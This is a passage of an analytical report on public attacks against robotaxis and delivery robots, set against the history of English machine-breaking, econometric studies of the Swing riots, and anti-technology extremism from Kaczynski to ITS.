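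In Denver, where Waymo started offering rides in September 2026, police believe one man has since thrown eggs at its cars at least 30 times. Stumpf's *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* reports that the man's own car belongs to a company that leases vehicles to rideshare drivers. Police1's *Man has trapped Waymos in cones and egged them 30+ times* (2026) describes the same company as a supplier to a rival of Waymo. If he drives for a living, he may be protesting against a competitor that needs no drivers, which would make this case closer to machine-breaking than any other in this record. This is a guess based on the car's registration, since police have not publicly identified him and he has given no reason.

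It is also unclear whether he has committed a crime. The Denver District Attorney's Office said it did not believe he had, "because there was no damage", although officials were still investigating in early December. Waymo disagrees, and says it has had to take the cars out of service and pay up to $2,000 for cleaning.

### Delivery, security and humanoid robots

Delivery robots are smaller and slower than cars, and easier to tip over. The Business Times' *This robot will deliver your food, if it doesn’t get smashed first* (2026) recounts a year of attacks across American cities. A crowd in Los Angeles surrounded and pounded one robot, and a man in Miami tried to throw another off a bridge. A pedestrian in Los Angeles crouched to look a robot in its LED eyes, told it "You suck" and kicked it. Three men in Sacramento filmed themselves slamming a robot onto the pavement. They posted the video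 with the caption "Protecting the world from AI", and it drew nearly 2.5 million views.

The Sacramento caption is one of the few explicit statements against AI by people who attacked a machine on the street. It might be sincere, or it might be a joke that the men thought would attract viewers. The large audience would have been a reward in either case.

Other people object to the robots without damaging them. Carolyn Marvin, a 78-year-old retired professor of communications, made a habit of blocking delivery robots in Philadelphia for a few minutes by standing in front of them. Police arrested her for it on October 14, 2026 (Sottile, 2026, *This retired professor was arrested for blocking a delivery robot*). She says she will do it again. Marvin acts in daylight and under her own name, so her conduct is much closer to civil disobedience than that of the men in Sacramento, though both stopped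 a robot from delivering food.

The robots can also be a nuisance. At the end of August 2026, several robots from the company Coco bunched together and clogged a Chicago sidewalk. Coco blamed a deployment error and apologized, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026). Nobody attacked those robots, but people who have to step into the road to get around one can resent it without having any view about AI.

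Security robots provoke a more specific complaint, because their job is to watch people. In 2017 an animal charity in San Francisco used a Knightscope patrol robot outside its building, and homeless people nearby said the robot harassed them. Someone reportedly knocked it over and smeared it with barbecue sauce. The attack was not the only reason the charity withdrew the robot that December, as the city had also objected that it was using the sidewalk without a permit.

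Humanoid robots are still uncommon on American streets, and a prominent alleged attack on one looks more like entertainment than protest. In 2025 the company behind Rizzbot, a humanoid with a large social media following, sued a livestreamer for allegedly punching and choking the robot during a broadcast.

### How often it happens

There is no public rate of attacks per mile or per vehicle for robotaxis. The federal database that comes closest counts crashes, and IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* notes that companies do not have to report how many miles they drive. Waymo publishes its mileage (271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026), but there is no matching count of attacks.

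Attacks are probably rare relative to the amount of driving. According to Stumpf, Waymo now drives 4 million miles a week, so even a hypothetical 20 attacks a week would mean one for every 200,000 miles. The number of attacks should rise as fleets grow, even if the public becomes no more hostile.

A count of incidents would also be a weaker measure of public hostility than it seems. Police or prosecutors attribute the 30 eggings in Denver, the 17 tire slashings and the four later incidents in San Francisco to three people, one for each series.

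Semafor's *Robot companies contend with human mischief* (2026) gives one rough figure for delivery robots. Ali Kashani, the chief executive of Serve Robotics, said that people kicked, rode on or defaced the company's robots in less than 1% of 100,000 trips. That means fewer than 1,000 trips, but not how many fewer. The figure is the company's own and would be hard to check against police records, because Serve calls the police only when a situation is dangerous.

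### What the companies changed

In June 2025, Waymo made the clearest response to an attack when it stopped sending its cars into downtown Los Angeles during the protests. CBT News reported that Waymo also paused service in parts of San Francisco where protests were likely. The cars kept running elsewhere in both cities.

Larger cuts in service have had causes other than attacks. Barmann reports that Waymo suspended all its freeway trips in May 2026 after its cars had trouble in construction zones. InsideEVs has since reported that Waymo took its cars off all American highways after a ban in California. On July 4, stalled Waymos blocked key streets in San Francisco, and Mayor Daniel Lurie asked the state for new rules on how driverless cars handle big events. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023 after one of its cars struck a pedestrian and dragged her along the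 road. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business the following year, partly because of the cost.

Waymo's cars need cameras to drive, and the footage has also become useful evidence of vandalism. The company's stated policy is to give police recordings only in response to a valid legal request, such as a warrant, and to narrow or contest overly broad requests. The policy predates the Los Angeles fires. It can also keep victims from getting footage. Watson asked for the video of the attack on his taxi, and Waymo refused, saying he had no proper legal justification. According to Barmann, police could not seek a warrant for the video unless Waymo wanted to press charges.

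Waymo sometimes calls the police itself. Ars Technica's *Two teens learn the hard way not to do toy gun drive-bys* (2026) reports that in July 2026 two teenagers in San Mateo, California, allegedly shot gel beads from the back of a robotaxi while drinking. The company stopped the car and called officers, who detained them. Critics who call the cars surveillance devices and passengers who want more protection from attackers make nearly opposite demands of the company on this issue.

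In Chandler, Waymo had been reluctant to pursue some of the people who harassed its vans. In July 2024 it filed its first civil suits over damaged vehicles, against two people in the San Francisco area, according to Jalopnik's *Waymo Is Suing 2 Alleged Vandals For Over $270,000 In Damages*. Waymo sought about $22,000 in compensation and $66,000 in punitive damages from the defendant in the tire case, The Independent reported. It accused the other defendant, a Tesla driver, of deliberately ramming one of its cars. In both suits the punitive damages were about three times the compensation, so the company seems to have wanted to deter others as well as recover its costs.

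Delivery companies have relied more on design. Coco's robots have an alarm, which its operations manager says "tends to deter tampering", though it may encourage some children. Kashani says Serve's robots can withstand being kicked over, though they would need to be sturdy anyway to cope with curbs and careless pedestrians. Serve's cleaners remove graffiti at night, he said, "unless it looks cool". Both executives told Semafor that abuse was too infrequent to be a notable cost.

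## Machine-breaking in England, 1811 to 1832

The best-known machine-breakers were the Luddites, English textile workers who began attacking knitting frames in 1811 and later moved on to looms and cloth-finishing machines. In 1830 farm workers destroyed hundreds of threshing machines in the Swing riots. Historians can use court records, letters and newspaper reports from both waves to study whether breaking the machines achieved anything, which is still hard to judge for attacks on robotaxis.

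Griffin's *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots* traces machine-breaking back to 1675, when silk weavers in a poor part of London spent four days breaking and burning new looms.

### The Luddites

The Luddite attacks began in Nottinghamshire, where people made stockings on knitting frames, which had existed for about 200 years. Merchants called hosiers rented many of the frames to knitters in the surrounding villages. By early 1811 trade was poor, wages were falling and food was expensive. Textile workers had petitioned Parliament for protection, once supposedly with 130,000 signatures, and had got almost nothing.

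In February and March 1811, before any frames were destroyed, knitters in the village of Arnold took the wires out of knitting frames and left them in churches. The hosiers could have the wires back if they paid fair rates in cash instead of goods, hired only workers who had served an apprenticeship, and stopped using larger frames to make cheap, low-quality stockings. The hosiers did not agree, and on the night of March 11 a crowd destroyed about 60 frames. A public meeting then condemned the attacks but restored the old rates of pay, which calmed the knitters for a while.

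The attacks resumed that autumn, as hosiers made more use of "wide" frames, on which they could employ women for less than they paid men. On November 10, Luddites forced their way into a hosier's house in Bulwell, and one of them died in the attack. They destroyed all the wide frames and the furniture but left the ordinary frames alone. Later they also broke ordinary frames if the owner paid reduced wages or had women work them. The Luddites cared more about how an owner used a frame than about what type it was, and they partly wanted to keep women out of the trade.

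The knitters of Nottinghamshire signed threatening letters as "General Ludd", after a Ned Ludd who had supposedly smashed knitting frames in Leicester in 1779. They made their living on machines, although "Luddite" now means someone who dislikes new technology, and modern neo-Luddite groups have adopted the word in that sense.

In early 1812 the attacks spread north. Yorkshire's croppers, skilled men who trimmed the surface of finished cloth by hand, attacked the shearing frames that could do their job. Within two weeks they had destroyed most of the frames around Leeds, except those in the largest mills, or frightened the owners into disabling them. In Lancashire the main targets were power looms, and the attacks merged with food riots and radical politics. In April, armed defenders drove off an attack on William Cartwright's mill at Rawfolds, Yorkshire, killing two Luddites. The croppers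 then turned on mill owners and murdered one, William Horsfall, on his way home from market.

In Nottingham, officials and leading hosiers created a £2,000 fund to reward informers, and the government stationed troops in the area. Parliament raised the maximum penalty for frame-breaking from 14 years' transportation, meaning exile to a penal colony, to death. These measures did not work immediately, because many local people sympathized with the Luddites. Frame-breaking continued into March 1812. Griffin thinks organized machine-breaking in the cloth trades eventually ended because repression was harsh and direct action could not undermine the big factories.

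### The Swing riots

Farm laborers traditionally spent the winter threshing, which meant beating the crop with a flail to separate the grain from its husks. This work provided up to half of their winter income, according to *Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020). A horse-driven threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive, and a water-driven one about ten times. Laborers in eastern England had already attacked threshing machines in 1816 and 1822.

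The first attack on a machine in the Swing riots was on August 24, 1830, in the Elham Valley in Kent. A group of laborers, craftsmen and small farmers had warned local farmers to stop using their machines, and broke the machines of those who ignored the warning. The first men convicted could have been transported for seven years, but the court sentenced them to four days in jail. Workers elsewhere took the sentence as a sign that the men had been right, and by late November the riots had spread across much of southern England. Letters signed "Swing", the name of a fictitious captain, threatened farmers, landowners and clergymen.

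The rioters demanded an end to the machines, but also higher wages and more generous poor relief, the public support that each parish gave its poor. Some small farmers backed them, hoping to lower the tithes they paid to the church. Groups that broke a machine often asked for money for the "work". In parts of Hampshire with few threshing machines, crowds destroyed two workhouses instead. The first threshing machine in West Sussex had been installed nearly 40 years before the riots there, so the novelty of the technology cannot explain their timing.

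The government sent troops, local authorities swore in special constables, and special courts tried nearly a thousand cases in the worst-affected counties. According to the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé, whose figures Griffin cites, courts across the country heard 1,976 cases. The authorities imprisoned 644 people, transported 505 to Van Diemen's Land (now Tasmania) and executed 19.

### Bargaining by riot

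Hobsbawm offered the most influential explanation of machine-breaking in his 1952 essay "The Machine Breakers", where he called it "collective bargaining by riot". Parliament banned trade unions from 1799 to 1824, and workers scattered among villages would have struggled to sustain a strike even without the ban. But an employer whose machines were broken could not simply carry on with cheaper labor. Workers could therefore break a machine to put pressure on its owner without objecting to the machine itself.

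Some machine-breaking was clearly a bargaining tool. In 1789 striking miners near Newcastle smashed the pumping engines at several collieries. The pumps had not taken anyone's job, but deep mining was impossible without them, so breaking them stopped all work. The wires in the Arnold churches were an even more obvious example.

The explanation is less convincing where the machine itself was the grievance, as shearing frames were for the croppers in Yorkshire. At Bulwell, the attackers could have smashed the ordinary frames too if they had only wanted to hurt the hosier's business. These cases limit Hobsbawm's argument more than they refute it, because he claimed only that machine-breakers did not necessarily oppose machinery. A pay rise alone would not have satisfied workers who, according to an essay from History Cooperative, also wanted to keep control over how they worked and to influence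 which kind of machine would prevail.

Workers sometimes broke machines even where they had organized, which contradicts Hobsbawm's further claim that machine-breaking belonged to places where unions barely existed. In the 1770s the Nottingham stocking makers had an association powerful enough to influence who represented the town in Parliament. When a bill to regulate their wages failed, they still destroyed some 300 frames belonging to an employer who had testified against it. Wiltshire cloth workers had an early form of union in 1802 and combined strikes with arson. Hobsbawm's claim fits the Luddite villages around Nottingham better, since the historian Matthew Roberts has found that unions and lawsuits mattered little there. Griffin, who had earlier suggested otherwise, accepts this finding.

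### Whether threshing machines caused the unrest

Riots were more common in parishes with threshing machines, which suggests that the machines were more than convenient targets. Caprettini and Voth compared 9,674 parishes, using a list of riots compiled by local historians. They identified machines from agricultural surveys and by searching 118,758 issues of regional newspapers for advertisements, mostly for farms with a threshing machine or from manufacturers naming their customers. The probability of a riot was 26.1% in parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6% in the others. When they adjusted for population density, the share of farm workers, distance from Elham and other differences, each recorded machine was associated with 0.35 to 0.39 more riots, compared with an average of 0.31 riots per parish.

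These figures alone do not show that the machines caused the riots. Farmers might have bought machines in places where laborers were already desperate for other reasons, or avoided buying them where they expected trouble. Caprettini and Voth therefore looked for something that affected where the machines went but had no other influence on riots. They chose the amount of clay in the soil, which riots could not change. Wheat was the only grain that early machines could thresh profitably, and English farmers preferred to grow it on light soil because heavy clay held too much water.

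The calculation has three steps:

1. Compare machines. A parish with only heavy soil had about 0.033 fewer recorded machines than a parish with none.
2. Compare riots. The heavy-soil parish also had about 0.214 fewer riots.
3. Divide the difference in riots by the difference in machines, which gives about 6.5 additional riots for each additional machine.

The result looks implausibly large, partly because most of the machines did not appear in the newspapers. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of these parishes had appeared in advertisements for the machines. As a rough correction, if the records included about one machine in nine everywhere, the estimate would be closer to 0.7 riots for each machine in use, which is much easier to believe.

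The method also fails if soil affected unrest in some other way. For instance, wheat-growing parishes might have relied more on casual labor, which would have made a bad winter worse there with or without machines. Caprettini and Voth found that soil type was unrelated to spending on poor relief, to occupations and to earlier unrest. This is reassuring, but their record of earlier unrest contains only 679 incidents over about 70 years.

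The link between machines and riots was about a third as strong in parishes close to manufacturing towns as in distant ones, probably because laborers near towns could leave for other work. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed most of the common land on which laborers used to graze animals. Caprettini and Voth could not use the soil method for these smaller groups of parishes, so they call the comparisons suggestive.

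Poor harvests and low wages also contributed to the riots. In an interview with the American Economic Association, Voth compared the riots to a wildfire, arguing that someone will always throw a match, so we need to explain why the forest was dry. The machines seem to have been one of the underlying causes, which is hard to reconcile with the view that rioters attacked them only for bargaining leverage. The finding does not apply to the Nottinghamshire Luddites, whose frames were generations old.

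### Effects on the machines

The Swing riots probably delayed the spread of the threshing machine. In many districts it did not come back into general use until about 1840, which Griffin considers arguably the rioters' greatest success. Farmers who repaired or replaced their machines often became victims of arson. The length of the delay is harder to measure because Caprettini and Voth's count of machines stops in 1830. Fear may not fully explain the delay. The radical journalist William Cobbett claimed in 1831 that threshing machines were not profitable, and if so, farmers lost little by going without them.

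Machine-breaking had mixed results in the textile trades. Riots in 1776 and 1781 kept spinning jennies, which spun several threads at once, from spreading widely in Somerset until the late 1780s. The Wiltshire attacks of 1802 held back new finishing machines for several years, except in the factories of the most determined owners. The Yorkshire Luddites stopped small workshops but not the big, guarded mills. Machine-breaking worked best against owners who could not protect their machines and had little to lose by giving them up.

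### Effects on the workers

The workers' gains were mostly small and brief. Nottingham's knitters won better rates in March 1811, but later agreements collapsed because some employers ignored them. Many farmers and parishes raised wages during the Swing riots and cut them again once the danger had passed. As early as December 4, 1830, road workers from one Sussex parish marched to the magistrates to complain that the parish had broken its promise.

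Other gains lasted longer. Landowners began setting aside plots that laborers could rent to grow food, and where the machines stayed away, men kept their winter threshing work. In 1816 Cobbett had told the Luddites that money saved on wages would pay for work elsewhere. Even if he was right, that did not help a laborer in Kent who needed winter work. But the courts also had some people hanged and hundreds transported to Australia, so it is unclear whether the laborers as a group were better off.

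### Effects on politics

At most 3% of the English population could vote in 1830. Most of the growing industrial cities had no members of Parliament, while some nearly empty boroughs had two. The Whigs and a few Radicals wanted a limited reform, which the Tories opposed. In March 1831 the reform bill passed a vote in the House of Commons by 302 to 301. The prime minister, Earl Grey, wanted a safer majority, and the election that followed was in effect a referendum on the bill. The reformers' average share of the seats in English constituencies rose from 42.9% in 1830 to 56.6%.

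Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution*, examined whether the riots had frightened voters into supporting reform. For each of the 244 English constituencies, they counted the riots within 10 kilometers and compared the count with the share of seats that reformers won in 1831, allowing for how the constituency had voted in 1826. The riots were not associated with the results of the summer 1830 election, most of which took place before the unrest, so they were not simply more common in places that already favored reform.

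Again, places with riots might have differed in some hidden way from places without them. Aidt and Franck dealt with this by using walking time from Sevenoaks, the Kent village where they place the first disturbances, on August 3. The riots spread along the roads, so places closer to Sevenoaks tended to have more riots. The method works only if distance from the village had no other influence on the vote. Sevenoaks is near London, so they also adjusted for each constituency's connection to the capital.

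By the simplest estimate, the riots account for about half of the reformers' gains, or roughly seven percentage points. The other methods give estimates two to five times as large. The largest estimate exceeds the reformers' total gain, which is possible only if they would have lost ground without the riots.

Saiegh (2024), in *Reassessing the Link between Revolutionary Threats and Democratization*, argues that this gap between the estimates arose because Aidt and Franck ignored how the effect varied between places and with the number of riots. In Saiegh's reanalysis, the evidence supports neither the claim that the riots were instrumental in passing the reform nor the claim that voters acted out of fear of revolution. The larger estimates are therefore a poor basis for saying that machine-breaking brought about reform, though a smaller effect remains possible.

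In *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize*, a study of the one-vote majority of March 1831, Aidt and Franck found that peaceful agitation and mass support for reform also played an important role. The House of Lords rejected the reform bill in the autumn after the election, and it became law only in June 1832, after a month of unrest in the industrial towns.

The Great Reform Act raised the share of English people who could vote from 2–3% to 4–6%. Farm laborers still could not vote, so if the riots did help to pass the act, the main beneficiaries were people with property.

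### Merchant's comparison with AI

The journalist Brian Merchant compares the Luddites with today's critics of AI in *Blood in the Machine* (2023). He describes the Luddites as skilled workers, not technophobes, who fought the unregulated use of machines that destroyed their livelihoods and who had no lawful way to stop it. He sees workers who resist the big technology companies as being in a similar position.

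The history supports much of Merchant's portrait of the Luddites. They tried petitions before they broke machines, and they spared machines they didn't object to. The comparison also helps explain people who object to what an employer does with AI rather than to the technology. It fits the attacks on robotaxis less well, because few of the known attackers seem to have lost work to a machine.

One important difference between threshing machines and AI is who owns them. A laborer who broke a threshing machine in Kent might know the farmer who owned it, and the farmer could stop using it the next day. A few large companies own the most capable AI models, and an employer who replaces staff with AI usually rents it from one of them. Anything a dismissed worker could break nearby would probably belong to someone with little say over the technology.

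AI is also much easier to replace than a threshing machine. A farmer whose machine was broken had to repair it or buy another, and many could not easily do either. An AI model is software, so its owner can keep copies and run them in another building. Destroying computers can cost a company a lot of money and delay its work, but the model survives, as Waymo's driving software survived the fires in Los Angeles.

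Finally, the Luddites and the Swing rioters had almost no lawful power. Most could not vote, and for the Luddites even joining a union was a crime. Most adults in today's democracies can vote, organize and sue. Merchant could reply that these rights achieve little when companies have enough influence over governments, and that may sometimes be true. But people who lose a vote still had a lawful way to object, so the excuse that nothing else was possible is much weaker now than in 1811.

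Merchant also sees a precedent in the decline of violence over machines in later decades, as governments introduced regulation and welfare. That may be right about the industrial age as a whole, but it doesn't explain the end of the Swing riots well. By the time attacks on threshing machines became rare, the courts had transported hundreds of people and, as Griffin points out, few machines were left to break. Parliament's next major change to poor relief, in 1834, made it harsher.

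## Anti-technology extremism before the AI boom

Anti-technology extremists believe that technology is one hostile system that must be destroyed, by violence if needed. No employer could satisfy them, because they object to electricity, computers and modern medicine as parts of that system. The Luddites, by contrast, spared machines they did not object to, and a mill owner in Yorkshire could have satisfied the croppers by giving up shearing frames.

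*Stop the Machines* (Lubrano, 2025) identifies four beliefs that anti-technology extremists share. They see technology as a "megamachine" that fuses people and devices into a single whole, and they want to defend nature and humanity against it. They expect an apocalypse that will destroy the present order, and they believe individuals or small cells should hasten the collapse without waiting for a leader. They do not necessarily consider every device equally harmful. According to the research network GNET, AI has become a major focus for them because it is a powerful symbol of the whole system.

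This definition excludes most people who worry about technology. Someone who wants to halt AI development but values other technology, such as antibiotics, is not an anti-technology extremist. Neither is someone who would like to live without electricity but does not interfere with other people's supply.

### Ellul and the idea of a technological system

The idea that technology forms a single system owes much to Jacques Ellul, a French sociologist and lay theologian. His best-known book, published in French in 1954 and in English as *The Technological Society*, is about "technique", his term for machines and all the other methods that people have rationally worked out to make an activity more efficient.

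The New Atlantis' *Confronting the Technological Society* illustrates the idea with standardized school tests. Once the tests exist, teachers, publishers and officials all work on raising scores and forget the purpose of education, although nobody decided that they should. Ellul concluded that technique had become autonomous, developing according to its own rules while the people who run it adapt to its requirements.

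Critics objected that Ellul's concept of technique was too broad. The philosopher Albert Borgmann complained that Ellul tried to explain everything by technology without making clear what technology was. An early reviewer thought the thesis was largely true by definition. If every efficient method counts as technique, it is hard to imagine a social change that would prove Ellul wrong.

Ellul did not advocate bombings. His forecast described what would happen if people failed to assert themselves, and he later proposed an "ethics of nonpower", in which people agree not to do everything they are capable of. Mosaic's *The Unabomber, Technology, Nihilism, and a World without Moral Order* (2023) notes that Ellul corresponded with Theodore Kaczynski but never became an anti-technology radical.

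### Kaczynski's argument

Kaczynski was an American mathematician who gave up his post at Berkeley in 1969 and moved to a cabin in Montana. He turned Ellul's diagnosis into a case for revolution in a 35,000-word manifesto, which he signed "FC". UnHerd's *Is anti-tech terrorism the wave of the future?* (2021) quotes a summary by the political theorist Sean Fleming, which has five steps:

1. Modern technology is one self-perpetuating system that humans do not control.
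2. Human beings are biologically and psychologically unsuited to living in it.
3. If it keeps developing, it will either destroy humanity or subjugate it completely.
4. Since nobody can control the system, nobody can reform it, and only a revolution can prevent the catastrophe.
5. Left-wing activism is a false rebellion that distracts people from the problem of technology.

In *Industrial Society and Its Future* (FC, 1995), Ted Kaczynski, writing as FC, argues that people do not control technology, partly by using the history of the car. At first nobody had to own one, and drivers could go faster and farther than before. Then cities spread out until most people could no longer walk to work and needed a car. Kaczynski thought most inventions follow this pattern. Each looks desirable by itself, but together they leave people dependent on distant companies and officials.

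The pattern is real. Kaczynski also claimed that a society can never give up a technology except for a more advanced one, but Germany closed its last nuclear power plants in 2023, and the Swing riots probably kept threshing machines out of many districts for years. He could have replied that the Germans still use electricity and that the threshing machines came back. By that standard, almost nothing short of industrial collapse would count as giving up a technology, and critics found the same difficulty in Ellul. The writer Evgeny Morozov recommends dropping "Technology" with a capital T and asking what particular technologies do to people.

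Kaczynski drew on the zoologist Desmond Morris and the psychologist Martin Seligman for his argument about whether people can live well with technology. *Searching for Ecoterrorism* (Fleming, 2024) traces their influence through the papers that the FBI found in his cabin. Kaczynski wrote that people need to go through a "power process", in which they pursue goals that take effort and reach some of them. Finding food once met this need, he argued, but now that survival is easy, people turn to "surrogate activities" such as sports, science or getting rich, which never quite satisfy them.

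Moen (2019), in *The Unabomber's Ethics*, objects that Kaczynski applied a double standard. Kaczynski admitted that "primitive man" was helpless against disease, but said he could accept it stoically because it was nobody's fault. An office worker could presumably be stoic about office work too. Moen slightly overstates his case in saying that Kaczynski considered only technology's negative effects, since Kaczynski acknowledged in the manifesto's first paragraph that industry had greatly lengthened lives in rich countries. But Kaczynski gave this benefit almost no weight and never explained why.

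Kaczynski expected humanity either to die out, perhaps because of intelligent machines, or to live on like well-kept domestic animals. He gave no good reason for ruling out other outcomes. As Moen points out, he insisted in a later book that no society can predict its own behavior for long, which ought to have made him less sure of the two outcomes he feared.

Moen finds similar fears in the work of Nick Bostrom and Julian Savulescu, philosophers who favor using technology to enhance humans. Bostrom, too, worries that competition will push people to build powerful AI before they know how to handle it. But both think a very good future is also possible, and they recommend research, stronger institutions and international cooperation.

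Kaczynski compared freedom to the land of a weak man with a powerful neighbor. The neighbor demands a piece, settles for half of what he demanded, and keeps coming back for more until the weak man has nothing. The analogy works only if freedom is a fixed amount that people lose as technology advances. But technology can also give people a great deal of freedom, as insulin does for a person with diabetes whom it keeps alive.

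Kaczynski also thought that revolution would be easier than reform, because people make greater sacrifices for a new world than for a rule about genetic engineering. But he also believed that groups that restrain their use of technology lose out to groups that do not. If so, a country that destroyed its industry would be at the mercy of any country that kept its own, and the revolution would have to succeed nearly everywhere at about the same time. Moen suspects that Kaczynski did not need to expect success, because if industrial life contains almost nothing of value, people lose almost nothing by trying to end it. The call for violence therefore rests mainly on his double standard about harm, and few people who reject it would find the rest of his argument persuasive.

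Kaczynski wanted a movement with a single goal and dismissed left-wing campaigns over race or sex as a waste of effort. The anarchist writer John Zerzan, for a time one of his closest allies, answered that forms of oppression are connected. Kaczynski's contempt for the left also won him unwanted admirers on the far right. In a 2020 essay, he called ecofascism "an aberrant branch of leftism" and rejected any idea of racial superiority.

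### Three milieus and two lines of attack

Lubrano finds anti-technology extremism in three milieus that otherwise have little in common.

| Milieu | Objection to technology | Usual targets |
|---|---|---|
| Insurrectionary anarchism | It helps "techno-elites" build a "prison-society" | Infrastructure, research centers and companies, mostly without killing |
| Eco-extremism | It is at war with wild nature | Researchers and universities, but also the public, whom members call "hypercivilized" |
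| Eco-fascism | It weakens a supposed bond between the white race and its land | Ethnic minorities and "race traitors", sometimes infrastructure |

Lubrano's earlier paper, also called *Stop the Machines*, covered only anarchists and radical environmentalists. Adding eco-fascists makes the category much deadlier, perhaps misleadingly. Lubrano's example of a recent eco-fascist attack is the 2019 shooting in El Paso, Texas, in which a gunman who blamed immigrants murdered shoppers at a Walmart. Such attacks resemble other racist massacres far more than sabotage.

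Kaczynski fits none of the three milieus well, although all of them quote him. HSToday's *Eco-Radicalism, Insurrectionary Anarchism, and Eco-Fascism* treats him as an inspiration for insurrectionary anarchism, and he called himself an anarchist in 1995. But Fleming found no sign that Kaczynski had read the major anarchist thinkers, and Kaczynski later called the label "a big, big mistake".

Lubrano also distinguishes three kinds of grievance. Technology can threaten people's material security, as it did the croppers', or what he calls ontological security, meaning people's ties to each other and to nature. It can also seem to threaten humanity's existence. He places the violent extremists in this existential category, but the eco-fascist complaint about people and land sounds more like an ontological grievance. The categories are probably more useful for sorting complaints than people, since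 one person often has several kinds of complaint.

*War Against Technology* (Lubrano, 2026) divides the violence into two kinds. Attacks on scientists and executives are propaganda of the deed, meant mainly to set an example and inspire others. In 2012, for example, the Informal Anarchist Federation wounded the head of an Italian nuclear engineering group. Attacks on power lines, railways and networks are meant to hasten the collapse of industrial society. They also tend to affect people the attackers have no quarrel with. In Grenoble in 2022, anarchists who wanted to hurt two electronics companies cut off power to thousands of people and hundreds of businesses.

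Nobody knows how common either kind of attack is, and the best-known cases are probably not typical. Lubrano points out that there is no comprehensive database of anti-technology violence, and that many of the incidents are classified in other databases as "left-wing", "right-wing" or "environmentalist".

### Computer offices in Toulouse

A group called CLODO began attacking computer companies around Toulouse, in southern France, in April 1980. Its initials stood for a committee to liquidate or subvert computers and also spelled a slang word for a homeless person. Early targets included Philips Data Systems, CII Honeywell Bull and International Computers Limited, where a fire caused about a million francs in damage. After two quiet years, the group bombed the computer center of the regional administration in January 1983, causing 30 million francs in damage. In October it burned offices of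 the American manufacturer Sperry to protest the US invasion of Grenada. One newspaper called the campaign "terrorism without terror", and nobody was seriously injured.

CLODO is a doubtful example of anti-technology extremism. Its members said they worked in data processing, were not machine-breakers, and thought it impossible to go back to a world without computers. They objected to how governments and employers used computers, above all for surveillance and keeping files on people. They hoped to set an example and to cause expensive delays, which combined Lubrano's two lines of attack.

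The group's last known attack was in December 1983, and the police never identified any of its members. The attacks made European companies and governments more aware of how vulnerable their computers were, but did not stop computers from spreading through French offices or lead to a lasting movement.

### The Unabomber's campaign and its readers

Between 1978 and 1995 Kaczynski killed three people and injured 23 with bombs. His targets included university scientists, corporate executives, computer stores and the airline industry. The FBI named the case "Unabom", for "university and airline bomber". In 1995 he threatened to kill again unless a newspaper printed his manifesto. The attorney general and the director of the FBI recommended publication, and *The Washington Post* printed the text that September. His brother recognized the writing style and helped the FBI find him. Agents arrested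 him in April 1996, and he died in prison in 2023.

Prosecutors argued that Kaczynski's ideology was a cover for hatred, and quoted a 1971 journal entry in which he called his motive "simply personal revenge". Fleming points out that the same entry describes revenge on "the whole scientific and bureaucratic establishment" for what it was doing to freedom. Kaczynski could have held both a private and a political grudge, but the political one better explains why he chose scientists over people who had wronged him.

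The bombs had no visible effect on the technologies Kaczynski feared. Computing and genetics advanced quickly during his years in prison. His ideas slowly gained some support. In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy, who called the bombings murderous and "criminally insane", admitted to seeing some merit in Kaczynski's reasoning. Kaczynski said that he had no one willing to put substantial time into research for him until 2011.

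Kaczynski's readers also included mass killers. ICCT's *Ted Kaczynski, Anti-Technology Radicalism and Eco-Fascism* (2022) recounts that Anders Breivik, who murdered 77 people in Norway in 2011, plagiarized Kaczynski's manifesto, and that the gunman who attacked a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, in 2022 quoted Kaczynski. Neither man attacked technology, so these cases show that Kaczynski appeals to violent people, not that a campaign against machines is growing.

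### The Earth Liberation Front

The Earth Liberation Front (ELF), a loose network of environmental saboteurs, did far more damage to property than Kaczynski but killed nobody. In 1998 its members burned buildings at the Vail ski resort in Colorado, causing $12 million in damage. According to HSToday, the ELF and the related Animal Liberation Front did nearly $43 million in damage in the United States over six years. The ELF called itself nonviolent because its attacks had not physically harmed anyone.

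That record is typical of environmental sabotage. Fleming cites a study that found only four fatal attacks among 11,562 illegal incidents linked to the environmental and animal rights movements from 1973 through 2010. Kaczynski carried out three of the four, and Fleming argues that he was not an environmentalist. Radical environmentalists tend to see nature as cooperative and life as sacred, which makes killing hard to justify. Kaczynski saw nature as a violent struggle and violence as a natural part of human life. The ELF opposed technology mostly for the damage it did to nature, so a clean enough technology might have satisfied some of its members, but Kaczynski wanted freedom from the technological system even if it solved its environmental problems.

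The Vail resort rebuilt, and in 2000 it opened the ski area that the arsonists had wanted to prevent. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, the government made domestic terrorism a priority. The FBI's Operation Backfire, which HSToday dates from 2004 to 2008, greatly reduced radical environmentalist sabotage in the United States.

### Individualists Tending Towards the Wild

Kaczynski's closest imitators appeared in Mexico. In April 2011 a group called Individualists Tending Towards the Wild, or ITS after its Spanish name, began sending bombs to scientists, many of whom worked in nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of molecules. Lubrano also blames the group for killing a nanotechnology scientist that year and for a parcel bomb delivered in 2017 to the home of Óscar Landerretche, who headed the Chilean mining company Codelco. The group or its offshoots have claimed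 attacks in Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Greece.

ITS has claimed 48 attacks, but that total may be too high. According to HSToday, the group falsely took credit for several murders in the United States. A group that wants to seem frightening also has reason to exaggerate.

Kaczynski repudiated ITS in 2012. The group had started from a position close to his, but it came to see all civilized people as the enemy and said openly that it had no hope of winning. By 2016 other extremists had disowned it too, and Lubrano thinks its activity has declined in recent years. There is no sign that it slowed nanotechnology, which laboratories worldwide were pursuing. It is hard to discourage a group by showing that violence fails when the group no longer expects its violence to achieve anything.

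### Burning phone masts in 2020

In the spring of 2020, as Covid-19 spread, a rumor went around that 5G mobile networks caused the disease or weakened people's resistance to it. The rumor was false, since viruses cannot travel on radio waves and Covid-19 spread widely in countries that had no 5G. Within a few weeks, people in Britain set fire to dozens of phone masts, and others threatened or assaulted telephone engineers. Many of the masts did not carry 5G, and one served a temporary hospital for Covid patients in Birmingham.

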